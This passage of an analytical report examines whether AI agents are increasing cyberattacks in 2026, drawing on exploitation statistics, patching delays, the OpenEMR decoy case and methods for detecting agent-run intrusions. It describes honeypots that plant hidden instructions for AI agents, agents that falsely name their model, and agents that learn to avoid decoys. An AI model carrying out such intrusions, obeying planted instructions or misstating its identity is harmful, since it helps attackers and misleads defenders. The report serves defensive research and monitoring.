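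Zero-days account for less than half of the growth Google found. They rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, while all exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited n-days rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven. VulnCheck uses a rougher test, counting a flaw as a zero-day if exploitation began on or before the day its CVE came out. By that test, their share was 23.6% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

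CISA's list is the only one of these that covers the autumn. It grew by about 25 flaws a month from January to July 2026, and by about 39 a month from August to 27 November. KBY Technologies compares the later period with the same months of 2025 and finds that additions more than doubled, from 72 to 152. That comparison slightly exaggerates the increase, because the 2025 count was low; CISA added 83 flaws from August to November 2024. It is safer to compare the later period with the first seven months of 2026, which gives a rise of about 60% in the monthly rate.

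The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but it also fits the surge in disclosures over the summer. CISA also records when it listed a flaw, not when attackers began to use it. The number of flaws that CISA marks as used in ransomware did not increase. There were 28 in 2026 and 29 in the same part of 2025, although CISA may mark more later.

KEV lists also count each flaw only once, however many victims it has, and they miss break-ins through stolen credentials altogether.

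### What share of flaws attackers use

VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it adds to its list of exploited flaws in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The two numbers cover different groups of flaws, because many of the newly exploited flaws were several years old. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate the ratio for a related reason. When more organisations issue CVEs, the number of published CVEs rises but the number of exploited flaws does not.

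A fairer comparison gives the flaws of each year the same amount of time to be exploited. VulnCheck also reports how many flaws attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 appear to cover the first half of each year:

| First half of | New CVEs | Exploited within 31 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20,000 | 196 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | about 24,000 | 194 | 0.8% |
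| 2026 | about 36,000 | about 200 | 0.6% |

Disclosures rose by 80% in two years, while the number of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed. The most recent count may rise slightly, because flaws disclosed in late June had barely had 31 days when VulnCheck counted. This is the best evidence that finding more flaws does not automatically lead to more exploitation. Attackers need only a few good flaws, and most new ones are in obscure products or are of little use to an intruder.

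Attackers might exploit flaws found by AI at a different rate. Of the 1,061 such flaws VulnCheck identified, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this normal because it is close to the overall ratio of 1.4%. But the overall ratio includes exploitation of old flaws, so it is too high a benchmark for new ones. Compared with the 0.6% in the table, AI-found flaws look about twice as likely to be exploited. That comparison overstates the difference, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for longer than a month. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

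One good reason to expect a higher rate of exploitation is that half of the AI-found flaws in Google's data let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at the most sensitive software.

Project Glasswing has led to very little exploitation so far. Of the 23,019 findings that Anthropic reported, VulnCheck could trace 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those. Most of the rest are still secret, so attackers cannot look them up. In *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) counts only 27 released patches for the 1,611 findings on Anthropic's public list by 21 July. Anthropic had already reported 97 patches in May, so the list was probably out of date.

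### Time to exploit and its traps

Published figures for the time to exploit vary widely. Google's incident-response company Mandiant puts the mean at minus seven days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier means as 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. The security company Flashpoint found an average of 44 days for 2025, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. Rapid7's average for high-severity flaws was three days in the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

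A negative figure means that exploitation began before the patch came out. A few extreme cases can make an average negative, so Mandiant's average is not enough to show that exploitation routinely begins before the patch, as Kutscher concludes. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though owners had five days to patch nine of the ten.

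All these figures leave out flaws that nobody has exploited, which are the great majority. An average of three days therefore applies only to flaws that attackers have used. As far as anyone knows, they will never use a typical new flaw. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis*, a guide to this kind of statistics, warns that dropping cases in which the event has not happened yet makes the event seem to happen sooner than it does.

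Recent flaws have also had less time to be exploited late, and better sensors can find earlier dates for the same attacks. A small example shows how each of these affects the median:

| | Days from disclosure to first known exploitation | Flaws exploited | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0, 20, 120, 400, 900 | 5 | 120 days |
| Year 2, if attackers speed up | 0, 10, 80, 150, 300 | 5 | 80 days |
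| Year 2, if attackers don't change but sensors improve | 0, 5, 80, 360, 860 | 5 | 80 days |
| Year 2, if nothing changes but researchers count after six months | 0, 20, 120 | 3 so far | 20 days |

In the second and third rows, the median falls by a third while the number of exploited flaws stays at five, but attackers have become faster only in the second row.

StackHawk (2026), which sells security-testing software, accepts that figures for recent years are incomplete but argues that this can only pull the average time from disclosure to exploitation towards zero. This is wrong, because leaving out later attacks can also make the average negative. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws, one 20 days before disclosure, one 10 days before and one 60 days after. The average is plus 10 days, but until the third attack happens, the average of the other two is minus 15.

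The sensors that detect attacks have certainly improved. CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports from servers running its free software, became a source for VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was the first to report exploitation of 64 flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* counted 432 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, and the count for the first half of 2026 was 63 higher. CrowdSec's reports can't explain the whole increase, because it was already contributing to part of the 2025 count and others would eventually have noticed some of the same attacks. But a rise of this size could easily depend on which organizations are looking for attacks.

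The starting dates are unreliable too. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the website, which showed the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days. Hardly anyone kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and a CVE record does not give the date a flaw actually became public. The site also defined the end point both as the first attack and as the first available exploit. It counted 320 zero-days in 2024, whereas the commercial database VulnDB had 89. The objections are sound, although the critic works on VulnDB.

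VulnCheck's breakdown by age helps to explain its own falling median:

| Age of the flaw at first known exploitation | 2025, average per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1–31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32–365 days | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year | 160 | 148 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The share exploited within 31 days rose only from 38% to 39%. The median fell mainly because attackers began exploiting more flaws that were one month to one year old and fewer older ones. A surge in disclosures could cause this even if nobody worked faster, because more of the available flaws would be new and attackers would tend to pick newer ones.

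The increase in the second row is harder to dismiss. Exploitation that began in the first month after publication nearly doubled, as one would expect if AI were helping attackers turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks. The increase may partly reflect faster publication of CVEs, since an attack that would have come before publication counts as coming after it if the CVE appears a few days sooner.

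### OpenEMR in November 2026

An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, free software for keeping medical records. More than 100 CVEs for flaws in the software came out in November 2026. VulnCheck, one of the organisations that issue CVEs, published many of them in two batches, on 8 and 13 November. It also ran real, vulnerable copies of OpenEMR as decoys in seven countries.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived on 9 November. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers used eight flaws, six of them new and two from earlier in the year. They stole database passwords from the decoys and installed software that would let them return.

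How much exploitation this case shows depends on what is counted. Attackers used only six of the more than 100 new flaws against the decoys. Of the 1,053 attacks, 594 used the same flaw, and 637 came in a spike on 17 November, nine days after the first batch of CVEs. The average address made 88 attacks, and one attacker can use several addresses, so only a handful of people may have been involved. The attacks hit decoys, so they don't measure how many clinics lost data.

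None of the eight flaws was on CISA's list when Baines wrote on 4 December. A clinic that patched only what CISA listed would have left all eight unpatched. Such omissions are common. CISA had listed 12 of 61 flaws that attackers used on VulnCheck's decoys in the first half of 2026.

OpenEMR also shows how sensors affect the recorded time to exploit. VulnCheck knew when the CVEs would appear and had decoys in place almost immediately, so it could record a delay of one day. If nobody had been watching, the first evidence might have come from a clinic weeks later, and the recorded delay for the same attack would have been much longer.

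It's unclear how much AI contributed. Baines describes the attackers' tools as "purpose-built (or AI-built)", and a skilled person can also write an exploit in a day if the published description is detailed enough. The case supports the old worry that disclosure helps attackers as well as defenders. Disclosure gave people who had never thought of attacking OpenEMR many reasons to look at it, and at least some of the attackers also tried older flaws.

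### Exploits written by AI

The first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit came in May 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their implementation mistakes probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

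Most AI-written exploit code that researchers see is of poor quality. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025 for flaws disclosed that year, covering 10,480 CVEs. The number of flaws with an exploit in their first year rose 16.5%, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, including code that did not work.

According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, about 40% more per month than in 2025. They accepted about 45% of those on GitHub as genuine, down from about 51% in the previous two years. If submissions to GitHub grew at the same pace as the total, the monthly number of genuine exploits there rose by only about 23%.

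The most common reason for rejection was that a project contained no exploit. Many of these projects were AI-written summaries with plenty of emojis, or empty placeholders. The next most common reason was that a project contained AI-generated code that looked like an exploit but didn't work. Peterson thinks people post these fakes to spread disinformation, attract attention or improve their CVs.

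Fake exploits waste defenders' time, since some security products treat any public exploit as a sign of danger without testing it. They probably waste some novice attackers' time too. Experienced attackers need public code less. In January 2026, about a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs had used still had no public or commercial exploit.

The number of public exploits is therefore a poor measure of what attackers can do. An agent that can test its code against a copy of the vulnerable program, as in the cyber ranges, will discard the versions that fail, and its owner has no reason to publish the one that works.

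### How fast owners install patches

Time to exploit matters to an owner mainly in comparison with the time it takes to patch. On most measures, patching is far slower. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* finds that most large organisations need about five months to halve the number of vulnerabilities they have open at any one time. Assuming that they fix a steady fraction each day, the share still open after t days is

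**share open = 0.5^(t/150)**

The last column shows what would happen if they worked twice as fast:

| Days after disclosure | Still open now | Still open at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |
| 30 | 87% | 76% |
| 80 | 69% | 48% |

Patching everything twice as fast would help a good deal against an exploit that arrives after 80 days, but hardly at all against one that arrives on the third day. For the fastest attacks, system owners need automatic updates or a separate emergency process for the few flaws that matter. CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days when a flaw is under attack, easy to exploit automatically or exposed to the internet.

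Organisations fix dangerous flaws faster than the table implies, but not nearly that fast. The security company Qualys studied more than a billion records of fixes for flaws on CISA's list, from 10,000 organisations over four years. According to a summary on daily.dev, 63% of critical flaws were still unfixed after seven days, up from 56%, even though security teams were fixing 6.5 times as many flaws. In the third quarter, 71% of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked occurred within the same seven days.

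Verizon's annual study of data breaches similarly found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws from CISA's list that they detected on their systems, according to *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026). Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year.

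The gap makes the danger look greater than it is, because the time to exploit is measured only to the first known attack on anyone. A particular company may not face that exploit for weeks, or ever. The number of groups exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw rose from one to six in three days, and the largest wave of attacks on OpenEMR came more than a week after the first. Agents threaten this delay most directly, since one operator can use a new exploit against a long list of targets as soon as it works. Nobody appears to publish the time between the first attack and mass exploitation, which would be more useful to the parts supplier than the time to the first attack.

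### Growth in number and in speed

The number of exploited flaws has risen since 2025 by between a tenth and two-thirds, depending on which flaws a list includes, and the increase is greatest for serious ones. Attackers also exploit some flaws sooner, most clearly in the first month after disclosure, but the evidence on speed is weaker. Much of the fall in the median time to exploitation could come from better sensors and a larger supply of new flaws.

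Rapid7's head of intelligence, Christiaan Beek, is more sceptical. He said that AI-driven discovery had exploded but the matching exploitation "hasn't materialized". He cited AI's 8% share of what Rapid7 tracked, but Pogorelec describes this as a share of threat reports, not incidents, so it is weak evidence that AI plays a small role in real attacks. Beek is right that exploitation has not kept up with discovery, but he overstates the case if he means that it has not risen, since Rapid7's own count was 18% above the average quarter of 2025.

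Even a large increase in exploitation would have a limited effect on total break-ins, because many intruders get in by other means. Verizon attributes 31% of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities and Mandiant 32% of intrusions, while Rapid7's infographic gives only 7%. If break-ins through flaws doubled and nothing else changed, the total would rise by about 31% on Verizon's figure and 7% on Rapid7's.

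Flaws disclosed in 2026 may also be exploited in later years. More than a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 had been public for over a year. If owners leave the much larger number disclosed this year unpatched for as long, attackers will have far more old flaws to choose from in 2027 and 2028, and better agents to exploit them.

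## Whether agent-run attacks are easier or harder to detect

Counts of incidents and exploited flaws both depend on someone noticing an attack, and counting agent-run attacks also requires working out that an agent was responsible. A parts supplier might notice within minutes that its files have been encrypted but never learn whether a person or an agent did it. Most of the agents that attackers used in late 2026 were fairly easy to notice because they tried so many things. Agents that work through stolen accounts are harder to notice, and victims can seldom prove that an intruder was an agent.

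### Signs of an agent at work

The NCSC calls the current frameworks noisy and, Martin reports, also found that they search exhaustively. An agent looking for a way into the supplier may try every login page and forgotten service, and each failure can leave a trace. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. A careful person who takes ten actions has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm, while an agent that takes 94 has a more than 99% chance.

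*AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that took 94 actions on one of Amazon's decoys in 12.7 minutes, without a syntax error. The decoy imitated a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. Within ten seconds of reading the list of tools, the agent had obtained fake cloud credentials, tested them and opened a second connection. It later tried five ways of moving some test data, switching whenever one failed.

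The FBI's notice of 5 December lists the signs in the first column below. Most of them have other possible explanations:

| Sign | Why an agent might produce it | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of requests to many services | It works through a list without pausing | An ordinary scanner |
| Failed requests that return, altered, within seconds | The model reads the error and adjusts | A script with variations prepared in advance |
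| Immediate use of newly found credentials | It tests whatever it finds | A script that steals and tests passwords |
| The word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to websites | The framework adds it | An authorised test, or someone imitating ARTEX |
| New account names created within seconds | It sets up several at once | An administrator's set-up program |

Attackers can remove the most obvious of these signs. The FBI warns that attackers may change the label after their first look at a target, and that some labels contain reassuring words such as "authorized". The internet addresses in the FBI's notice also go out of date, because cloud companies reassign them to innocent customers.

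### Stolen accounts and quieter tools

An agent that logs in with a valid password doesn't need to try many ways of getting in. Control Risks, a consultancy, describes attackers who connected Anthropic's Claude Code to outside tools through MCP. The agent used standard programs and legitimate, often privileged access, so it looked much like a developer or administrator to a security team. Security software is better at detecting malicious programs than malicious use of normal ones.

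Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* argues that agents could also work slowly, copying out data a little at a time within ordinary traffic. This is plausible because an agent loses almost nothing by waiting, whereas a person who waits three weeks could have been attacking someone else. But a slow attack gives up the advantage of speed, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the owner is to change the stolen password or find the intruder by chance. Palo Alto Networks also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in warning about such attacks. The NCSC has so far warned only that agents may become harder to detect "if future frameworks prioritise stealth".

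A long operation can still include bursts of conspicuous activity. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day AI-run intrusion that used eight identities in four Amazon cloud accounts. At one point it made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No language model chooses actions one by one that fast, so an ordinary program must have sent them, presumably at the agent's direction. Elastic used records of the intrusion to write two detection rules.

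### More alerts, and more of them real

Noticing an attack also requires someone to read the right alert. A company's security software checks events such as logins and file transfers, and the number of alerts it raises is

**alerts = hostile events × detection rate + harmless events × false-alarm rate**

Take a company with a million events a day, and software that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

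| Hostile events a day | Detection rate | Real alerts | False alarms | All alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 999 | 1,989 | 50% |
| 1,000, from quieter agents | 20% | 200 | 999 | 1,199 | 17% |

When attacks increase, a much larger share of alerts are real, because the number of false alarms depends on the number of harmless events, which hardly changes. The share of investigations spent on false alarms falls from 99 in 100 to one in two, but the team has almost twice as many alerts to read. At ten minutes per alert, the daily work rises from 168 hours to 332, or from about 21 eight-hour shifts to 41.

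A team that can't grow will therefore miss more hostile events, even though its software works as well as before. If the team reads 1,000 randomly chosen alerts a day, it misses about one hostile event every five days in the first row and about 500 a day in the second. The NCSC has warned that the new kind of attack could "overwhelm traditional defenses", according to The Record.

The analysts' workload depends heavily on whether the software groups related alerts correctly. If ten agents caused the 990 real alerts and the software groups them by agent, analysts have ten extra cases to investigate instead of 990. Grouping is harder when intruders switch between accounts, as in the case Elastic describes.

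With a stealthier framework, as in the third row, the team would have a manageable number of alerts but would unknowingly miss 800 hostile events a day.

### Days to notice, minutes to move

The usual measure of detection is dwell time, the interval between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant puts the global median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 it was 146 days. According to a summary of Kutscher's post, victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves and learned of 34% from someone outside.

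Agents probably didn't cause the increase in 2025. Mandiant attributes it largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Such cases averaged 122 days, according to Endigest. Many intruders hid in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, which often lack the usual monitoring. The figures come from 2025 investigations, so they don't cover ARTEX.

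Dwell time can also rise because detection has improved. If a company finds five intrusions after 2, 5, 11, 20 and 60 days, the median is 11 days. If better monitoring then uncovers two more that had lasted 200 and 400 days, the median rises to 20.

A gang that breaks in often passes its access to another, such as a ransomware group. The median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which ComplexDiscovery's *Twenty-Two Seconds to Hand-Off* compares with the time an analyst needs to read an alert. Mandiant attributes the drop to gangs increasingly working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. The drop therefore reflects a change in how criminals do business more than any use of AI, and the second gang still has to do its damage after the hand-off.

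Speed matters more in the ARTEX intrusions that gained privileged access in under three hours. Greig reports that these attacks make many attempts that will set off sensors, but move too fast for defenders to keep up easily.

### Letting software respond

Because agents move quickly, the FBI recommends that software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and that staff review the decision afterwards. In the earlier example, a false alarm cost £10,000 and an attack cost £200,000, so disconnecting a server was worthwhile if the chance of a real attack exceeded 5%. By that rule, software should disconnect servers when half of alerts are real, but not when only 1% are. In practice, no company would tolerate 999 needless disconnections a day.

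Cheaper actions are easier to automate. If a false alarm costs £10 because an employee has to log in again, and logging an intruder out reliably stops the attack, then logging users out is worthwhile even when only one alert in 20,000 is real. But an intruder with a second stolen account would be back within seconds, so the benefit may be smaller than this suggests.

There is more evidence that AI speeds up investigation than that it can safely contain an intruder. Sophos (2026), a security company, finds that AI cuts investigations of known attack patterns from hours to minutes, but does not replace the systems that detect suspicious behaviour. CPO Magazine writes that agents can already find threats, but that automated containment is a much longer-term goal for Britain's Cyber Shield.

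Decoys can reduce false alarms. Legitimate staff have little reason to open a fake file of passwords, so almost anyone who does is worth investigating. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes research by the security company Horizon3.ai in which human testers fell for decoys about 37% of the time. AI models often fall for them too, according to *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026). Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) proposes traps that keep an agent busy with useless work while the owner responds. Tracebit, which makes decoys, tested nine such techniques against seven models in 773 simulated attacks on Amazon cloud systems.

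### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

Some decoys are designed to identify the kind of attacker. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one of the first, built for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. The decoy looked like a badly protected server that accepted remote logins. The researchers hid instructions in its welcome message, in some of its files and in its replies to common commands. One instruction was for any language model reading it to enter an odd command, and another was to name the first American president.

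An ordinary script would ignore these instructions, but a curious person might follow them, so the researchers added a timing test. Their own agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need longer to read and type. The timing test is not enough by itself either, because most ordinary scripts also answer in under 1.7 seconds.

In about three months the decoy received 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked as if they might have come from agents. One of the eight often had gaps of more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions. With so many attempts, a test that wrongly flagged one in a million would flag about eight even if none came from agents.

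Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* reports a total of 16,629,593 attempts by December 2025. Fourteen followed the hidden instructions, and three of those, or one in 5.5 million attempts, also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

These counts are good evidence that agents made up a tiny share of mass login attacks in early 2025, but they could miss many agents. The decoy offered only one kind of service, and newer models are better at refusing hidden instructions. The timing test may also be out of date. The agent on Amazon's decoy averaged eight seconds per action, so Palisade's test might have classified it as human.

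### Decoys that identify the model

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) later developed traps that need no hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, they built fake services that release valuable-looking credentials only after the visitor supplies certain information. On one, the visitor must name the AI model it uses and write short log entries about a planned change, much as a real company might require.

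The agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the first name an agent gave identified the right model in 76% of runs. Ignoring names that agents are known to give falsely, and taking the first plausible name left, raised this to 89%.

When an agent gives no usable name, the system compares its writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The researchers also identified the harness, the software that runs a model's commands, in 92% of runs with four harnesses, using behavior such as how long it waits for a slow reply. Agents told to hide their identity could still be identified to some extent by their writing.

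The visitors in these experiments were all agents, so the 90% does not show how often the traps would flag a person or a script as an agent, or how many real attackers would fall for the traps. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised 97% of common decoys when it had clues about what to look for, and 19% without them. If attackers' agents learn to avoid decoys, the number of attacks that decoys record will fall while real attacks continue.

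Other researchers have turned decoys against the attacker's software. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that six decoys built by the security company NebuSec ran their own code inside ARTEX's container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and a seventh did so in all eight of its runs.

### Scripts that look like agents, and agents that look like people

Without such traps, investigators often have to guess. In late August and early September 2026, someone stole 53 fake Amazon credentials from a set of decoys and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) found that the thief was running a plain script disguised as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies, although the activity looked like an agent's.

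The same confusion affects ordinary websites. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace that received 414,210 visits from software trying stolen passwords while posing as an AI agent, and a real agent that posed as a desktop browser.

Victims may also blame AI for an attack with little evidence. An attacker compromised 56 customer projects at the German web host Mittwald through a flaw in its MCP server. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but the only evidence it has offered is the timing in its logs, according to David (2026) in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*.

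Investigators probably miss AI use more often than they report it wrongly. Sophos could show that one group had used AI because the group left its development software on a device that Sophos could examine. In many incidents the victim's records contain no trace of AI, so Sophos thinks attackers probably use it more than any security company can prove.

The maker of a closed model can see what attackers ask it to do. But as more attackers use AI for the same techniques, Anthropic expects these requests to become less useful for judging how dangerous an attacker is, and the software attackers build around the model to become more useful.

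*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, had collected 289 published cases by 17 November. Based on the evidence for each, it lists AI use as confirmed in 146, strongly supported in 110 and suspected in 33. There are 177 cases from 2026 and 80 from 2025, or about 2.5 times as many per month. Cases in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work rose from 13 to 79. According to the site, its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, not what actually happened.

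### How detection changes the attack rate

The number of attacks that people attribute to agents depends on several things besides the number that agents carry out:

**recorded agent attacks = agent intrusions × share noticed × share recognised + other incidents wrongly blamed on agents**

Leaving out the wrongly blamed incidents for now, the recorded number can rise without any new attacks, or fall while attacks multiply:

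| | Agent intrusions | Noticed | Recognised as agents | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 40% | 10% | 8 |
| Investigators learn the signs | 200 | 40% | 60% | 48 |
| Agents become quieter | 600 | 20% | 5% | 6 |

Wrong attributions could outnumber correct ones where the figures are small. If victims also notice 2,000 intrusions by people and blame agents for 2% of them, every row gains 40 false cases. In the first row, 40 of the 48 recorded cases would then be false.

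Some of the rise in recorded agent attacks in autumn 2026 probably came from investigators getting better at recognizing them. The FBI published signs of ARTEX in November, which let investigators identify intrusions they would previously have logged without a cause. Better recognition can't explain the increase in Japan's breach reports, because companies must file those whether or not an agent was involved.

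But noisy agents can also increase those reports, because victims notice a larger share of intrusions. Faster discovery can have a similar effect for a short time. If victims usually find intrusions two months late and a new tool suddenly reveals them all, that month's count includes three months of intrusions, so it triples before returning to normal.

Counts of attempts are also an unreliable measure of the number of attackers, because one attacker can make many attempts. Amazon's decoys for AI software recorded about 689,000 hits in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to the Taiwanese news report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026). The median time for such an attack to reach a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Ordinary scanners could account for some of both changes. Even if agents made all the hits, the number of attackers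 may not have grown ninefold, because an agent that takes 94 actions where a person would take ten would produce about the same increase by itself.

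## What national security agencies should monitor

An agency that watched only decoy systems or only incident reports could easily mistake better detection for more attacks, or existing attackers with new tools for new attackers. It can tell these apart more reliably if it watches several indicators and decides in advance what a change in each would mean. Much of the data already exists, but AI companies, security companies, insurers and government agencies each hold part of it, and they often count different things.

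### Ten indicators

The table's last column uses short names for the four positions: "surge" (cheaper attacks mean many more of them), "bottleneck" (criminals are short of victims and payouts, not skill), "defence" (defenders gain more than attackers) and "everyday agents" (agents doing ordinary work cause intrusions themselves). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI are government bodies that test AI models.

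| Indicator | Who holds the data | Main bias | A rise would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the best closed and open-weight models on cyber ranges | AISI, CAISI, AI companies | Most ranges have no live defenders | Surge, weakly |
| Cost of a successful attack | Testers know the price of tokens; only criminals know the rest | Leaves out laundering and other human work | Defence (a fall supports surge) |
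| Stolen and resold model access | AI companies, security companies that watch criminal forums | Sellers exaggerate, and trade moves to closed channels | Surge |
| Attack consoles open to the internet | Companies that scan the internet | Includes authorised testers, misses hidden consoles | Surge |
| Separate attackers on honeypots | Amazon, VulnCheck and others that run decoys | Attackers change addresses or avoid decoys | Surge in attempts, not necessarily in break-ins |
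| Share of new flaws exploited within 31 days | VulnCheck, Google, CISA | Depends on who is looking for attacks and who issues CVEs | Surge |
| Time to exploit | VulnCheck, Google, Mandiant, Rapid7 | Leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited yet | Defence (a fall supports surge) |
| Patching delay | System owners, security companies, the NCSC | Security companies' customers may patch faster than other firms | Surge, and a longer one |
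| Confirmed incidents, with a field for AI use | CISA, the FBI, the NCSC, insurers | Victims must notice the intrusion and recognise the agent | Surge if the total rises; bottleneck if only AI's share does |
| Intrusions by agents nobody directed to attack | AI companies, firms that use agents | Companies choose what to look for and what to disclose | Everyday agents |

The first few rows are weak evidence because almost everyone, sceptics included, expects them to rise.

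None of the ten indicators directly tests the bottleneck view. To test it, an agency would also need to count ransom payments. If intrusions rose tenfold while payments only doubled, the sceptics would be right that something other than the number of intrusions limits how much attackers earn.

Time to exploit and patching delay are also more informative together, because the difference between them shows how long a typical system is exposed. According to an expert report from the US National Academies, AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term because finding flaws and writing exploits are easier to speed up than defensive work, such as checking alerts and coordinating a response across teams. If that is right, the time to exploit should fall faster than the patching delay. Suppose exploitation of a flaw typically begins after 80 days and the typical owner patches after 150, which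 leaves 70 days of exposure. If attackers halve their time to 40 days, owners have to patch within 110 days to keep the exposure at 70.

### Early signals and late counts

Model capability and the price of an attack are leading indicators, which change before the rate of attacks does. Confirmed incidents are a lagging indicator, and Britain's annual figures are especially late. Each November the NCSC publishes its count for the year to August, so an attack on 1 September 2026 will probably not appear in an annual total until November 2027.

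Leading indicators give more time to prepare, but they also give more false alarms. Suppose attacks jump in one quarter in ten, and an indicator rises before 80% of those jumps but also before 30% of the other quarters. Over 100 quarters, the indicator would rise 35 times, and attacks would jump after only eight of those rises, or 23% of the time.

If the agency waits until a second, independent indicator that is just as good also signals a jump, its warnings will be right 44% of the time, but it will miss 36% of the jumps instead of 20%. In practice, indicators are rarely independent. For example, one strong new open-weight model could raise the scores on cyber ranges, cut the cost of an attack and attract new users to attack frameworks in the same month.

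Warnings that are right a quarter of the time justify low-effort precautions, such as telling the owners of exposed systems to fix them, but not switching those systems off.

### Who is watching now

In the United States, CISA keeps its list of exploited vulnerabilities and helps victims respond to attacks. It has been short of staff. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was rebuilding its workforce in September while finishing a major regulation on incident reporting. The FBI takes reports from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It also learns from attackers' own machines, and its December notice describes password-testing scripts on them. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign hackers, so it may learn of campaigns that no victim has noticed, but it keeps most of what it learns secret.

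CAISI and AISI measure what models can do, not how many attacks take place. In March 2026, CAISI published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after release.

The NCSC has better data on patching than most. Since 2022 it has scanned internet-accessible systems hosted in the UK for vulnerabilities. According to SystemTek (2022), the agency looks for flaws that are common or especially damaging, estimates how exposed the country is after each disclosure, and tracks how quickly owners fix the problem. The scans are not limited to one security company's customers, so they avoid the bias of figures that are. But they do not reach machines behind a firewall, where intruders do most of their work.

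Martin reports that the government's planned £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV Centre), which will use AI to find vulnerabilities, will build on some of the NCSC's existing projects. TechTarget's *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (2026) argues that the success of the NERV Centre and Cyber Shield depends on execution as well as technology.

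The time owners take to fix a flaw after the centre tells them about it would be a better measure of success than the number of flaws found, because the centre could find thousands without making anyone safer. The government already measures something similar for its own systems. Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%* reports that a weakness in a department's DNS records, which direct visitors to the right website, could previously go unnoticed for nearly two months. Ministers can order departments to fix these weaknesses, but they have much less power over private companies.

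### What AI and security companies can see

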